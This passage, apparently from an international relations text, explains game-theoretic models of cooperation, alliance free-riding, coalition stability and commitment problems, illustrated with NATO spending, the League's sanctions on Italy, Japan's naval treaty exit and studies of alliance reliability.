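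In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to worry about gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell's account seems the most useful of the three for predicting breakdown, because an observer can estimate how costly a war would be more easily than how much a government minds its partner's success. It suggests that allies who are not considering war with each other should seldom quarrel over relative gains for security reasons, though they may quarrel over shares for many other reasons.

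An agreement can also be a loss by one measure and a gain by another. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after their 1962 war. India got less territory than it wanted, but it also benefited from the goodwill that followed, which gave it a reason to keep an agreement whose terms favoured China.

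## Who pays for a benefit that everyone shares

Allies can agree on the threat, trust one another and care about the future, and still spend too little on their common defence. Olson (1965) gave a general reason in *The Logic of Collective Action*. If C's army deters the rival from attacking A, A is safer even if it spends nothing. If C cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, A benefits from the more stable climate as much as C does. Economists call such benefits public goods because the provider can't exclude anyone from them, and one more beneficiary takes little or nothing from the rest.

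Suppose each of ten equal states can make a contribution that costs it 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. The group gains 10, but the giver gets back only 1 and so loses 2.5. If all ten contribute, each ends up with 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and if none do, each gets nothing. But whatever the others do, a state does better by not contributing. Each state is therefore tempted to free-ride, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

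Unlike in the realist account, a state can free-ride without any change in its interests. It can also do so without cheating, by promising little or never joining an agreement. Governments deal with the same problem at home by taxing people, but no authority can tax states.

### Why the largest ally pays most

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked how much each member of an alliance would spend if it considered only its own interest. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence but value it differently because they differ in size.

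Suppose, to use our own numbers, that a unit of defence costs 3. When the alliance already has Q units, one more is worth 12 − Q to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 9 units and Little Atlantis 6. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys, so each has less reason to buy its own. Big Atlantis still wants a total of 9. At that level, another unit is worth only 1.5 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none. Big Atlantis pays the full cost of 27, though a third of the benefit goes to its ally.

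The two also end up with too little defence. A tenth unit would cost 3 and be worth 4.5 in all, 3 to Big Atlantis and 1.5 to Little Atlantis, but neither would gain by buying it alone.

Real alliances are less lopsided. Free protection leaves a small state with more money, and it may spend some of that on its own forces. Olson and Zeckhauser also expected the imbalance to disappear in an all-out war, when a state wants all the defence it can get. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation added more and more to Allied strength.

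Big Atlantis could threaten to leave its ally undefended, but Little Atlantis has good reason not to believe the threat. If the enemy took Little Atlantis, it would be stronger and Big Atlantis would be worse off. Cutting its own forces would hurt Big Atlantis more than its ally, because Big Atlantis values them more. A signed treaty weakens the threat further by committing Big Atlantis to help before the allies have settled who pays.

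### What NATO's spending shows

In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share they spent on defence. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Larger economies tended to spend a higher share, but there were major exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, at 7.7 percent.

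Portugal's army in Angola was fighting an independence movement, which was a purely national purpose, though it may also have added to NATO's total strength. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some disagreement among allies can help an alliance, because members with fears and quarrels of their own keep larger forces than they would for the common cause alone, though they coordinate those forces less well.

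They also tested the theory on NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members split the cost of these by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of every addition. In our example, if Big Atlantis paid two-thirds of the price of each unit and Little Atlantis one-third, both would want exactly 10 units, the best number for the pair. In 1960 the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and 74 percent of their military spending, but paid only 37 percent of these shared costs. Smaller members tended to pay more relative to their incomes. This supports the theory, but imperfectly, because the facilities were in continental Europe and became the host countries' property.

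Later researchers found that the pattern depended on what kind of defence the allies were buying. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, explain that until 1966 NATO relied mainly on the American threat of nuclear retaliation, which could protect one more ally at no extra cost. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Troops who guard one stretch of border can't guard another, so an ally that neglected its own army might invite attack. Some military spending, such as Britain's on operations in Northern Ireland, benefits only the state that pays for it.

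Among NATO members, the correlation between size and defence burden was significant from 1950 to 1966. After 1967 it was mostly insignificant, and Sandler and Murdoch found none for the 1990s. They expected it to return as NATO took on crisis management outside its territory, which helps all members whether or not they send forces. *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) cites work that finds richer members carrying a disproportionate share again from 2004 or 2010.

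All these correlations could have causes other than free-riding. *Free-riding in alliances* points out that large states have wider interests, so they might spend more even if nobody relied on them. An ally that spends less may be getting more for its money, since cooperation lets countries produce security more efficiently, according to *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*.

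A better test of free-riding is whether a state spends less on defense when its allies spend more. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) finds this pattern in NATO between 1991 and 2022, most of all in spending on equipment. But *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) finds little evidence, across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, that members with a small share of their alliance's combined economy free-ride. NATO may be unusual because one member provides so much of the protection and can't easily withhold it from the others. Free-riding seems to be a serious problem in alliances like that, but not in all alliances.

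### Why the coalition stops at four

The ten equal states could try to solve their problem with a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied how many states would join one. In his model, each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose separately. He assumed that signatories always keep their word, so the only problem left was getting states to join.

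Outsiders never contribute, because each would lose 2.5 by doing so. Signatories contribute only if there are enough of them to cover the cost of 3.5 each.

| Signatories | Do they contribute? | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | none outside |

A treaty with five members would lose one. A member gets 1.5 by staying, but if it left, the other four would keep contributing and it would get 4. With four members, none would leave, because the treaty would then collapse. The remaining three would each lose 0.5 by contributing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5.

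A coalition of four is therefore the only stable one. The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65, and most of the 26 goes to the six that do nothing. Every state would rather be one of the six, so the decision to join is a game of chicken. The model doesn't predict which four will join.

When a contribution costs 6.5, the stable coalition has seven members. Six contributors would each lose 0.5, while seven each gain 0.5 and the three outsiders each get 7. Full cooperation would now bring each state only 3.5, even though the treaty looks more successful because more states have signed it. All ten join only if the cost is at least 9, and full cooperation is then worth at most 1 to each. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can attract nearly every state only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

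A clause that brings the treaty into force only when all ten states have ratified it doesn't help, because a state that refuses knows that the other nine would each get 5.5 by going ahead anyway and nothing by holding back.

The exact numbers come from Barrett's assumption that every contribution is the same size. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reviews a common alternative in which states choose how much to cut their emissions and each further cut costs more than the last. In that case, at most three states join. For example, if each unit cut is worth 1 to every other state and a state's cost is half the square of its cut, four members would cut 3 units each. A member that left would save 4.5 in costs and lose only 3 in benefits, because the other three would each cut one unit less. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 2, so no member gains by leaving.

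Real treaties often have far more members than this, which economists have called a paradox. Harstad describes one way a larger climate coalition could hold together. Countries invest little in clean technology just before a negotiation, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will face demands to cut more. If one country stays out, the others might sign only a short agreement, hoping it will soon come back. They then invest less because new talks are always close, and the extra emissions hurt the absent country too, which makes staying out less attractive.

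### Who does the punishing

Repetition seems to offer a solution. If all ten contribute every year, each gets 6.5 a year. A state that stops gets 9 that year, and nothing afterwards if the others then stop for good. By the earlier test of patience, a discount factor of only 0.28 would keep all ten contributing.

But the other nine would also be punishing themselves, and would all prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. Barrett therefore asked which punishments the punishers would want to carry out. The mildest punishment that works is for the cheat to contribute alone for one year while the others stop contributing. Each of the others gets 1 that year. In a group of ten, forgiving at once would give each of them 6.5, so they forgive. In a group of four, it would give each only 0.5, so they punish. In a group of five, it would give each 1.5, so they forgive, and the limit is again four.

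Barrett's punishers decide as a group. When states decide separately, punishment is itself a public good, because it discourages future cheating against everyone. The state that cuts off trade or sends a fleet bears the cost, so states that all want a cheat punished may each wait for another to do it.

### The League of Nations and Abyssinia

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, required its members to punish any member that went to war in breach of its Covenant. Article 16 treated such a war as an attack on all the other members, and required them to cut off trade and finance with the offender at once. Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. About fifty governments agreed that it had broken the Covenant, and from 18 November most of them stopped lending to Italy and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it arms, rubber, tin and some other materials,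 but the ban did not cover oil or coal.

The costs were uneven. Yugoslavia lost one of its main export markets. Under the Covenant, members were to support one another against such losses. Britain gave Yugoslavia some trade concessions, but these replaced only part of the lost trade. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part, and Switzerland applied only some of the measures.

Oil mattered most to Italy's army. A League committee reported in February 1936 that an embargo could take effect within about three and a half months if every supplier joined. But the United States was not a League member, and American companies had been selling Italy more oil than before. Any government that stopped its sales might lose them to a competitor.

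Mussolini also warned that an oil embargo could mean war. Britain had the largest fleet in the Mediterranean and would have done most of the early fighting. Its naval chiefs feared losing ships they might need against Japan, and its ministers wanted firm promises of French help, which France was slow to give. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, drew up a secret plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. The plan leaked and Hoare resigned, but the governments still did not ban oil sales. Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and the League's members ended the sanctions in July.

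Deterring later aggressors would benefit every government, so each had reason to fear bearing the burden for the others. This free-riding problem explains why even governments that wanted Italy stopped chose the measures that exposed them least. France had another reason to hold back. It wanted Italy as a partner against Germany, so it stood to lose if the League succeeded, however the members divided the burden.

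### Paying states to join, shutting them out and taxing their trade

Large allies often press small ones to pay more. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this ineffective and divisive, because a small member that pays little is already serving its own interests. Pressure that succeeds may also weaken the alliance. Conklin (2022), in *Defense Spending and Alliance Reliability*, finds that alliances tend to end early more often when members spend more on defence in peacetime, though the effect may be weaker when they expect a conflict. One possible reason is that a better-armed ally needs its partners less.

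Side payments change the incentive to contribute. In the game with a cost of 3.5, the four signatories could offer each of the six outsiders 2.5 a year, just enough to make contributing worthwhile. The payments would total 15, or 3.75 per signatory. Each signatory would end up with 2.75 instead of 0.5, and each outsider with 9. Every country would gain, but each would rather receive payments than make them. A signatory that left would save both its contribution and its share of the payments, so the scheme works only if the four can bind themselves. Harstad cites a model in which side payments lead to higher emissions, though other research finds that a large coalition of very different countries may need them.

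A smaller club can work if it withholds its benefits from states that don't contribute. Elias studied 144 requests that the United States made to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies were likely to free-ride 45 percent of the time, and the likelihood depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. A club can choose which states receive its intelligence, weapons or troops, but it can't choose which ones benefit from a stable climate.

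States can link climate cooperation to trade. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate has no comparable penalty.

In the ten-state game, a penalty of more than 2.5 would make joining worthwhile, but a small club may be unable to impose one that large. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.3, four members can impose a penalty of only 1.2, and the six outsiders stay out. Nine members can impose 2.7, which is enough to bring in the tenth and keep any of the ten from leaving. Tariffs also raise prices for the members that impose them, so each member again has a reason to leave the punishing to others.

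## Bargaining and shifting power

Each of Barrett's ten states knew what it would contribute. Bargaining theorists ask how states agree on such terms and whether the terms can last when power shifts between the states.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose states A and C both want a pact, but only two versions are possible, one favouring A and one favouring C. Fearon models this in two stages. First, the states go without a pact until one accepts the other's version. They then carry out that version in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where either can profit by cheating until the other notices.

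In one of his examples, the better version of the pact is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse version is worth nothing, and each state loses 5 a year without a pact. Both discount the future at 10 percent a year (a δ of about 0.9). Winning the contest brings an extra 1 every year, worth 10 today, but a state loses 5 a year by waiting instead of giving in. A will therefore wait only if C is likely enough to give in. If C gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, A's expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × 10 = 5 a year, which equals the loss. The same is true for C, so in equilibrium each gives in at that rate, at a moment the other can't predict. On average, it takes a year for one of them to give in, and the chance of a pact within the first year is 63 percent.

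If both states become more patient and discount at only 5 percent, winning is worth 20, but a year of waiting still costs 5. Each now holds out even if the other is only half as likely to give in, so the average wait doubles to two years. In general, it is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are A's shares of a yearly total of 1 under the two versions, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from having no pact. The wait is longer when the versions are further apart and shorter when the states lose more without a pact.

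Patience helps, however, once the states have a pact. To add a number of our own, suppose a cheat gets 20 a year until its partner notices, after which both lose the pact for good. The state with the worse version is the more tempted to cheat. It complies if:

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Δ is the time the partner needs to notice cheating, a is the state's gain from cheating (20), c is its yearly loss without a pact (5), and z is its payoff from complying (0). The right-hand side is about 0.22, so at a discount rate of 10 percent the pact holds if the partner would notice cheating within about 2.2 years.

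| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay in noticing that the pact can survive | Average wait for a pact | Chance of a pact within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 11.2 years | 5 years | 18% |

A long shadow of the future thus makes a pact easier to keep but slower to reach. The waits in the table come from the game's least efficient equilibrium, and in other equilibria one state may give in at once. The delay also depends heavily on restricting states to two versions of the pact. If they can propose compromises and know how much each loses without a pact, most bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Uncertainty about those losses can bring the delay back, because a state that loses little may wait to prove it.

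Trade talks often look like this contest. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Talks among several states can move faster, because the others may go ahead without a holdout. France and Germany used this threat when Britain delayed the Single European Act, the European Community's treaty on a common market. Fearon also notes that central banks quickly agree on short-lived plans to steady a currency, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades. This contrast fits the model only loosely, because he had no good way to measure how heavily each government discounted the future.

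### The commitment problem

States may also know exactly which deal they want and still be unable to make it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why two states sometimes fight even when they agree on how a war would probably end. Because war destroys wealth, both would be better off if they divided the disputed goods to match the expected outcome without fighting.

Secrecy about military strength can help cause a war. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia kept refusing Japan's offers of compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't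 dare to attack.

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when neither side has secrets. Both sides would prefer a particular deal to conflict, but one of them will later have reason to break it. For example, suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the benefit over all years is worth 10 today. One state is declining. If it breaks with its rival now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole benefit, and the conflict costs it 1. From next year on, its chance will be only 0.4.

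Breaking now: 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

Keeping the peace: at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 − 1) = 3.7

The 1 in the second line is this year's entire benefit, the most that the rival can hand over before power shifts. Even with that, the declining state does better by ending cooperation now. If its chance of winning were to fall only to 0.68, it could get as much as 1 + 0.9 × (0.68 × 10 − 1) = 6.22 from peace, and it would keep cooperating. It would end cooperation now only if its chance were going to fall below about 0.66.

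These numbers depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that victory is permanent, so a state that wins today keeps everything, no matter how weak it would otherwise have become. The second is that after the shift, the declining state gets only what it could win by fighting, because its rival demands everything else.

Suppose the rival also loses 1 from a conflict. It would get 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 if they fought now. A deal that gave the declining state 0.65 a year for ever would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rival, so both would prefer the deal to a conflict. But next year the rival could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, and it would no longer accept 3.5. The declining state can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the rival would keep to the deal.

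Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), relaxes the second assumption. The rising state might take only the 5 it could get by fighting and leave the declining state the other 5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the declining state, which is still less than 6. Powell shows more generally that peace fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting. In the example, what the rising state could expect to get by fighting grows by 2.5 in today's terms, while peace saves the two states only 2.

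The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.7 to 0.4 took ten years, at 0.03 a year, the declining state would never do better by breaking the agreement. An agreement to limit AI could face the same difficulty as one made during a rapid shift in power if the time for responding to a breach became very short.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. Fearon applies this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Tit for tat doesn't help, because by then the injured state will be too weak to retaliate effectively.

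A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But a concession can create the problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

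Powell adds a case that does not require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival every year, but doing so forever may cost more than a war that removes the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship.

### Japan and the naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to 60 percent of America's or Britain's, though many of its officers wanted 70 percent. The United States bargained from a strong position. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding planned to talk patiently with the other powers and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!"

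Japan accepted further naval limits at London in 1930. Its limits were 60 percent of the American figure for heavy cruisers and about 70 percent for cruisers and smaller warships combined, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. In 1934 Japan refused any ratio. *NO RATIOS*, a November 1934 press report in Papers Past, records a speech in which Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, called for the same upper limit for every navy.

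On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan wanted a new treaty and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. The exit was lawful. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, acknowledged in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

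The dispute only partly fits Fearon's model, in which states hold out for better terms. As in the model, Japan and its partners all said they wanted a treaty but disagreed about the ratio. But in the model, the state that loses less by having no agreement usually gets its way. American industry could outbuild Japan's, so Japan had more reason to give in than the United States did.

Shifting power offers another possible explanation. The American navy had stayed below its treaty limits for years, and in 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach them. Japan's relative strength would therefore fall even if everyone kept the treaty. Papers Past's *NAVAL POLICY* quotes a Japanese spokesman in January 1936 as saying that the American building programme was causing unease in Japan.

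A state in that position may want to act early, but leaving a treaty falls far short of the permanent victory in the model. Japan's exit also freed the United States to build more. Papers Past's *THE WITHDRAWAL* reports the view of Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, that the exit had made completing the American programme inevitable and would give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942.

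One could also describe Japan as a rising power that wanted terms to match its new strength. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, treat Japan and Germany before the Second World War as weak but rising, and note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that such states will keep the peace and let their power grow. If analysts can call Japan either rising or declining after the event, they can make the theory fit any outcome. Like the realist account of interests, the theory needs a measure of power taken beforehand.

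The rival explanation concerns politics inside Japan. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace a struggle between the Navy Ministry, whose leaders supported arms limitation, and officers of the Naval General Staff, who increasingly opposed it. The struggle peaked over the London treaty, which the chief of the staff, Kato Hiroharu, tried to block by appealing to the Emperor. The navy then claimed that the government had infringed the Emperor's right of supreme command by signing the treaty.

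The navy also campaigned in public. *Return to great power competition* describes how well-connected journalists argued each naval faction's case during the 1920s. The navy lost control of that debate after the London conference and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and in mid-1933 it began to argue its own case directly.

*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that Japan's navy was doing its job when it opposed limits it thought dangerous, and that the government failed by not putting diplomacy first. Fatton traces the navy's excessive influence to flaws in civil-military relations dating back to the nineteenth century. In a later book, he adds that the navy convinced policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

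The domestic account seems to better explain why Japan left. Japan had accepted ratios in 1930 despite the same industrial gap, and the new American programme gave it as much reason to keep a treaty that limited that programme as to leave. Bargaining theory better explains why the other powers wouldn't offer Japan equality to win its consent.

The two accounts can also fit together. In one version of Powell's model, leaders choose war because it helps them at home. Suppose the group in power keeps 70 percent of whatever the country has and leaves 30 percent to its domestic rivals. A settlement would bring the country 0.5 but give the group only an even chance of staying in power, so the group expects 0.25. A war offers an even chance of winning 0.9, and victory would raise the group's chance of staying in power to 90 percent. The group therefore expects about 0.30 from war and prefers it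 to settling, even though the country as a whole expects only 0.45 from war. Similarly, Japanese naval officers who gained influence at home from the end of the treaty could have wanted it to end even if that left Japan worse off.

No theory of this kind could have predicted Japan's decision with certainty. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that rationalist theories can explain the outbreak of war only as a matter of probability.

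### Where the four explanations disagree

Japan may have broken with the treaty because its interests had changed or because the treaty was badly designed. A realist would say that Japan's ambitions in China after 1931 no longer fitted a treaty that left it weaker than the United States and Britain. An institutionalist could reply that the treaty fixed the battleship ratio until at least 1936 and then let any member end it on two years' notice. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing agreements that were designed differently but whose members' interests had changed in similar ways.

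Realists and institutionalists also disagree about whether treaties change what states do or only record what they would have done anyway. The American navy stayed below the treaty limits for years, which suggests that Congress's reluctance to spend restrained it more than the treaty did. Yet under the same treaty, the United States scrapped battleships it had already begun to build, some of which it might well have finished otherwise. High compliance can't settle this question, since a state easily complies with a limit it had no wish to exceed. A harder test is whether a state still complies once doing so goes against its interests.

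Scholars also disagree about whether cooperation usually fails over its terms, over who pays, or over enforcement. Studies of actual negotiations tend to find that it fails over the terms. Fearon cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne's finding that fear of cheating did little to hamper the economic policy talks at the 1978 Bonn summit. But such studies leave out talks that never began because nobody expected to be able to enforce a deal.

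Fearon looked at American and Soviet arms control throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without serious talks. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and American officials said this made any agreement unenforceable. But many of them preferred an arms race anyway. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely and that this gave the United States "its maximum bargaining power". He expected the United States to get better terms by waiting.

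In the early 1960s, spy satellites made it much easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to check on each other's missiles. When they then negotiated their first treaties on strategic arms, they argued mainly about how many missiles each could have and which ones to count. Fearon concluded that agreeing on terms had been a greater obstacle than checking compliance. The case shows little about free riding, because two rivals that limit their arms can each drop their limits if the other doesn't reciprocate. Members of a large alliance often can't withhold their own contribution in the same way.

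## How often allies keep their promises

None of the four explanations predicts how often promises between states fail, but researchers have tried to measure this for military alliances. They list the wars of the past two centuries, find each warring state's alliances, and check what its allies did. Their estimates of how often allies kept their word range from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the time.

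### Reading what the treaties required

In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies honoured their commitments in 27 percent of cases, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 percent. Storm (2023) recounts these results in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research institute. Both studies measured whether a state joined its ally's war. Italy failed Germany and Austria-Hungary by that test in August 1914, although it had a good case that the Triple Alliance did not oblige it to fight.

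Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared each ally's conduct with what its treaty required and found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not require members to fight at all.

A later case shows how much a treaty's wording can matter. The United States limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan, a fellow member, in the 1971 war with India. Storm notes that a separate agreement of 1959 did.

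Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the count to 2003 and found that allies kept 50 percent of their commitments. An earlier, unpublished paper by Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay found 52 percent for 1816 to 1991. Most recently, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) updated the data and tried several coding rules in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* They concluded that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years.

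| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether the ally joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether the ally joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Whether the ally did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Whether the ally did what the treaty required | 50% |
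| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Whether the ally fought for its partner | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Whether allies fulfilled an alliance that a war invoked | About 67% |

Most of this research counts an alliance once for each war that activates it. A war that activates three alliances therefore adds three cases, and an alliance that no war activates is not counted.

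Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a conflict between states as a war only if it caused at least 500 battle deaths in twelve months. They counted an ally as helping if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, even if it left the war early. Storm objects to both definitions. The definition of war excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, because the attackers were not a state. The definition of help leaves out supplying weapons, stationing forces nearby or making a show of strength that ends the crisis.

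Storm's main example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled Kinmen, a Taiwan-held island near its coast. The United States, which had a defence treaty with Taiwan, sent aircraft carriers, escorted supply ships and provided new missiles, and Taiwan kept the island. Under the coding rule, the United States broke its promise because it did not join the fighting. Yet almost all American bilateral defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying how, when or on what scale.

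By this count, the United States has not kept its alliance commitment in any of the five cases Storm finds in the data since 1945. Two are crises over Taiwan and one is the war of 1971. The other two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

### The fall after 1945

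Berkemeier and Fuhrmann find that allies kept only 14 percent of their defence pact promises after 1945. Storm's totals imply that allies kept 36 of 59 such promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards. Counting all five American cases as promises kept would raise the later figure to 11 of 43, or 26 percent, so the strict definition of help in those cases explains only part of the fall.

The sample also changed. States have signed many more defence pacts since 1945, but wars have tested a much smaller share of them. Wars tested 53 percent of the 104 pacts in force at some time between 1816 and 1944, and 19 percent of the 178 in force at some time between 1945 and 2003. The earlier period had 59 tests of about 55 pacts and the later one had 43 tests of about 34, so a few pacts now have more influence on the result.

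Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly among multilateral alliances, which have three or more members. They attribute the low multilateral figure to a small number of closely related cases. For example, suppose wars test multilateral alliances 20 times, and 8 of the tests come from one long rivalry in which the allies always stay out. If allies keep their promises in 8 of the other 12 tests, they keep 40 percent overall, but 67 percent if the rivalry is excluded. The eight failures probably share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence of a general decline than eight unrelated failures would be.

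Such a series could arise from the wars between Israel and Arab states. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 and 1967, both times while the Arab League's defence treaty was in force. A treaty member that stayed out of both wars for the same reason could add two failures to the count.

Large alliances can also look unreliable when whole alliances are counted instead of individual allies. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds calculate separate estimates for each of the two. Suppose each ally keeps its word 90 percent of the time, whatever the others do. In an alliance of two states, a state that is attacked gets its partner's help 90 percent of the time. In an alliance of seven, it gets help from all six partners only 53 percent of the time. If an alliance counts as reliable only when every partner helps, the larger one looks much worse, even though its members are equally faithful.

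### Czechoslovakia in 1938

France had a defence treaty with Czechoslovakia, which Huang dates to 1924 in a University of Chicago thesis. At Locarno the following year, France promised immediate help if Germany attacked without provocation. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers lived. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give it up, and France warned that it would not fight if Czechoslovakia refused and war followed. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed on the transfer without Czechoslovakia taking part. Czechoslovakia gave in, and German troops occupied Prague the following March.

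The political scientists Nieman and Gibler describe this as France abandoning its ally. LeVeck and Narang, in *How International Reputation Matters*, record a French violation in 1938, presumably this one. But researchers who count only promises tested in war leave the case out, because there was no war. The treaty's text could justify that choice, since Germany never launched the attack that would have activated France's promise. But Germany didn't need to attack, because Czechoslovakia gave in once it knew France would not help.

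Adding this case to the 102 defence-pact tests would lower the share of promises kept only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.8 percent. Adding every similar crisis could change it much more. To do that, researchers would have to find all the states that gave way because their allies would not help, and all the challengers that backed down because an ally stood firm. They could not identify either group from records of wars alone.

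### Which promises a war tests

Attackers usually avoid states with dependable allies, so wars disproportionately test the promises of alliances that already looked weak. Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, examined disputes between 1816 and 2000. They treated recent changes in an ally's military strength as a public sign that its promise had become less reliable. Challengers were more likely to start disputes with states whose allies had undergone such changes.

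Those disputes were also less likely to escalate. Johnson and Wolford explain that a state usually knows at least as much about its ally as the challenger does. A state that expects its ally to desert it has good reason to make concessions, as Czechoslovakia did.

These two effects distort the count in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not. Challengers start disputes with 8 states that have reliable allies and 12 that have unreliable ones. If every dispute led to war, allies would keep 8 of 20 promises, or 40 percent, although 80 percent of alliances are reliable. Now suppose 2 of the 8 states with reliable allies back down, and 8 of the 12 with unreliable allies back down because they cannot count on help. The other 10 go to war, 6 with reliable allies and 4 with unreliable ones. Because the count includes only wars, the figure rises to 60 percent.

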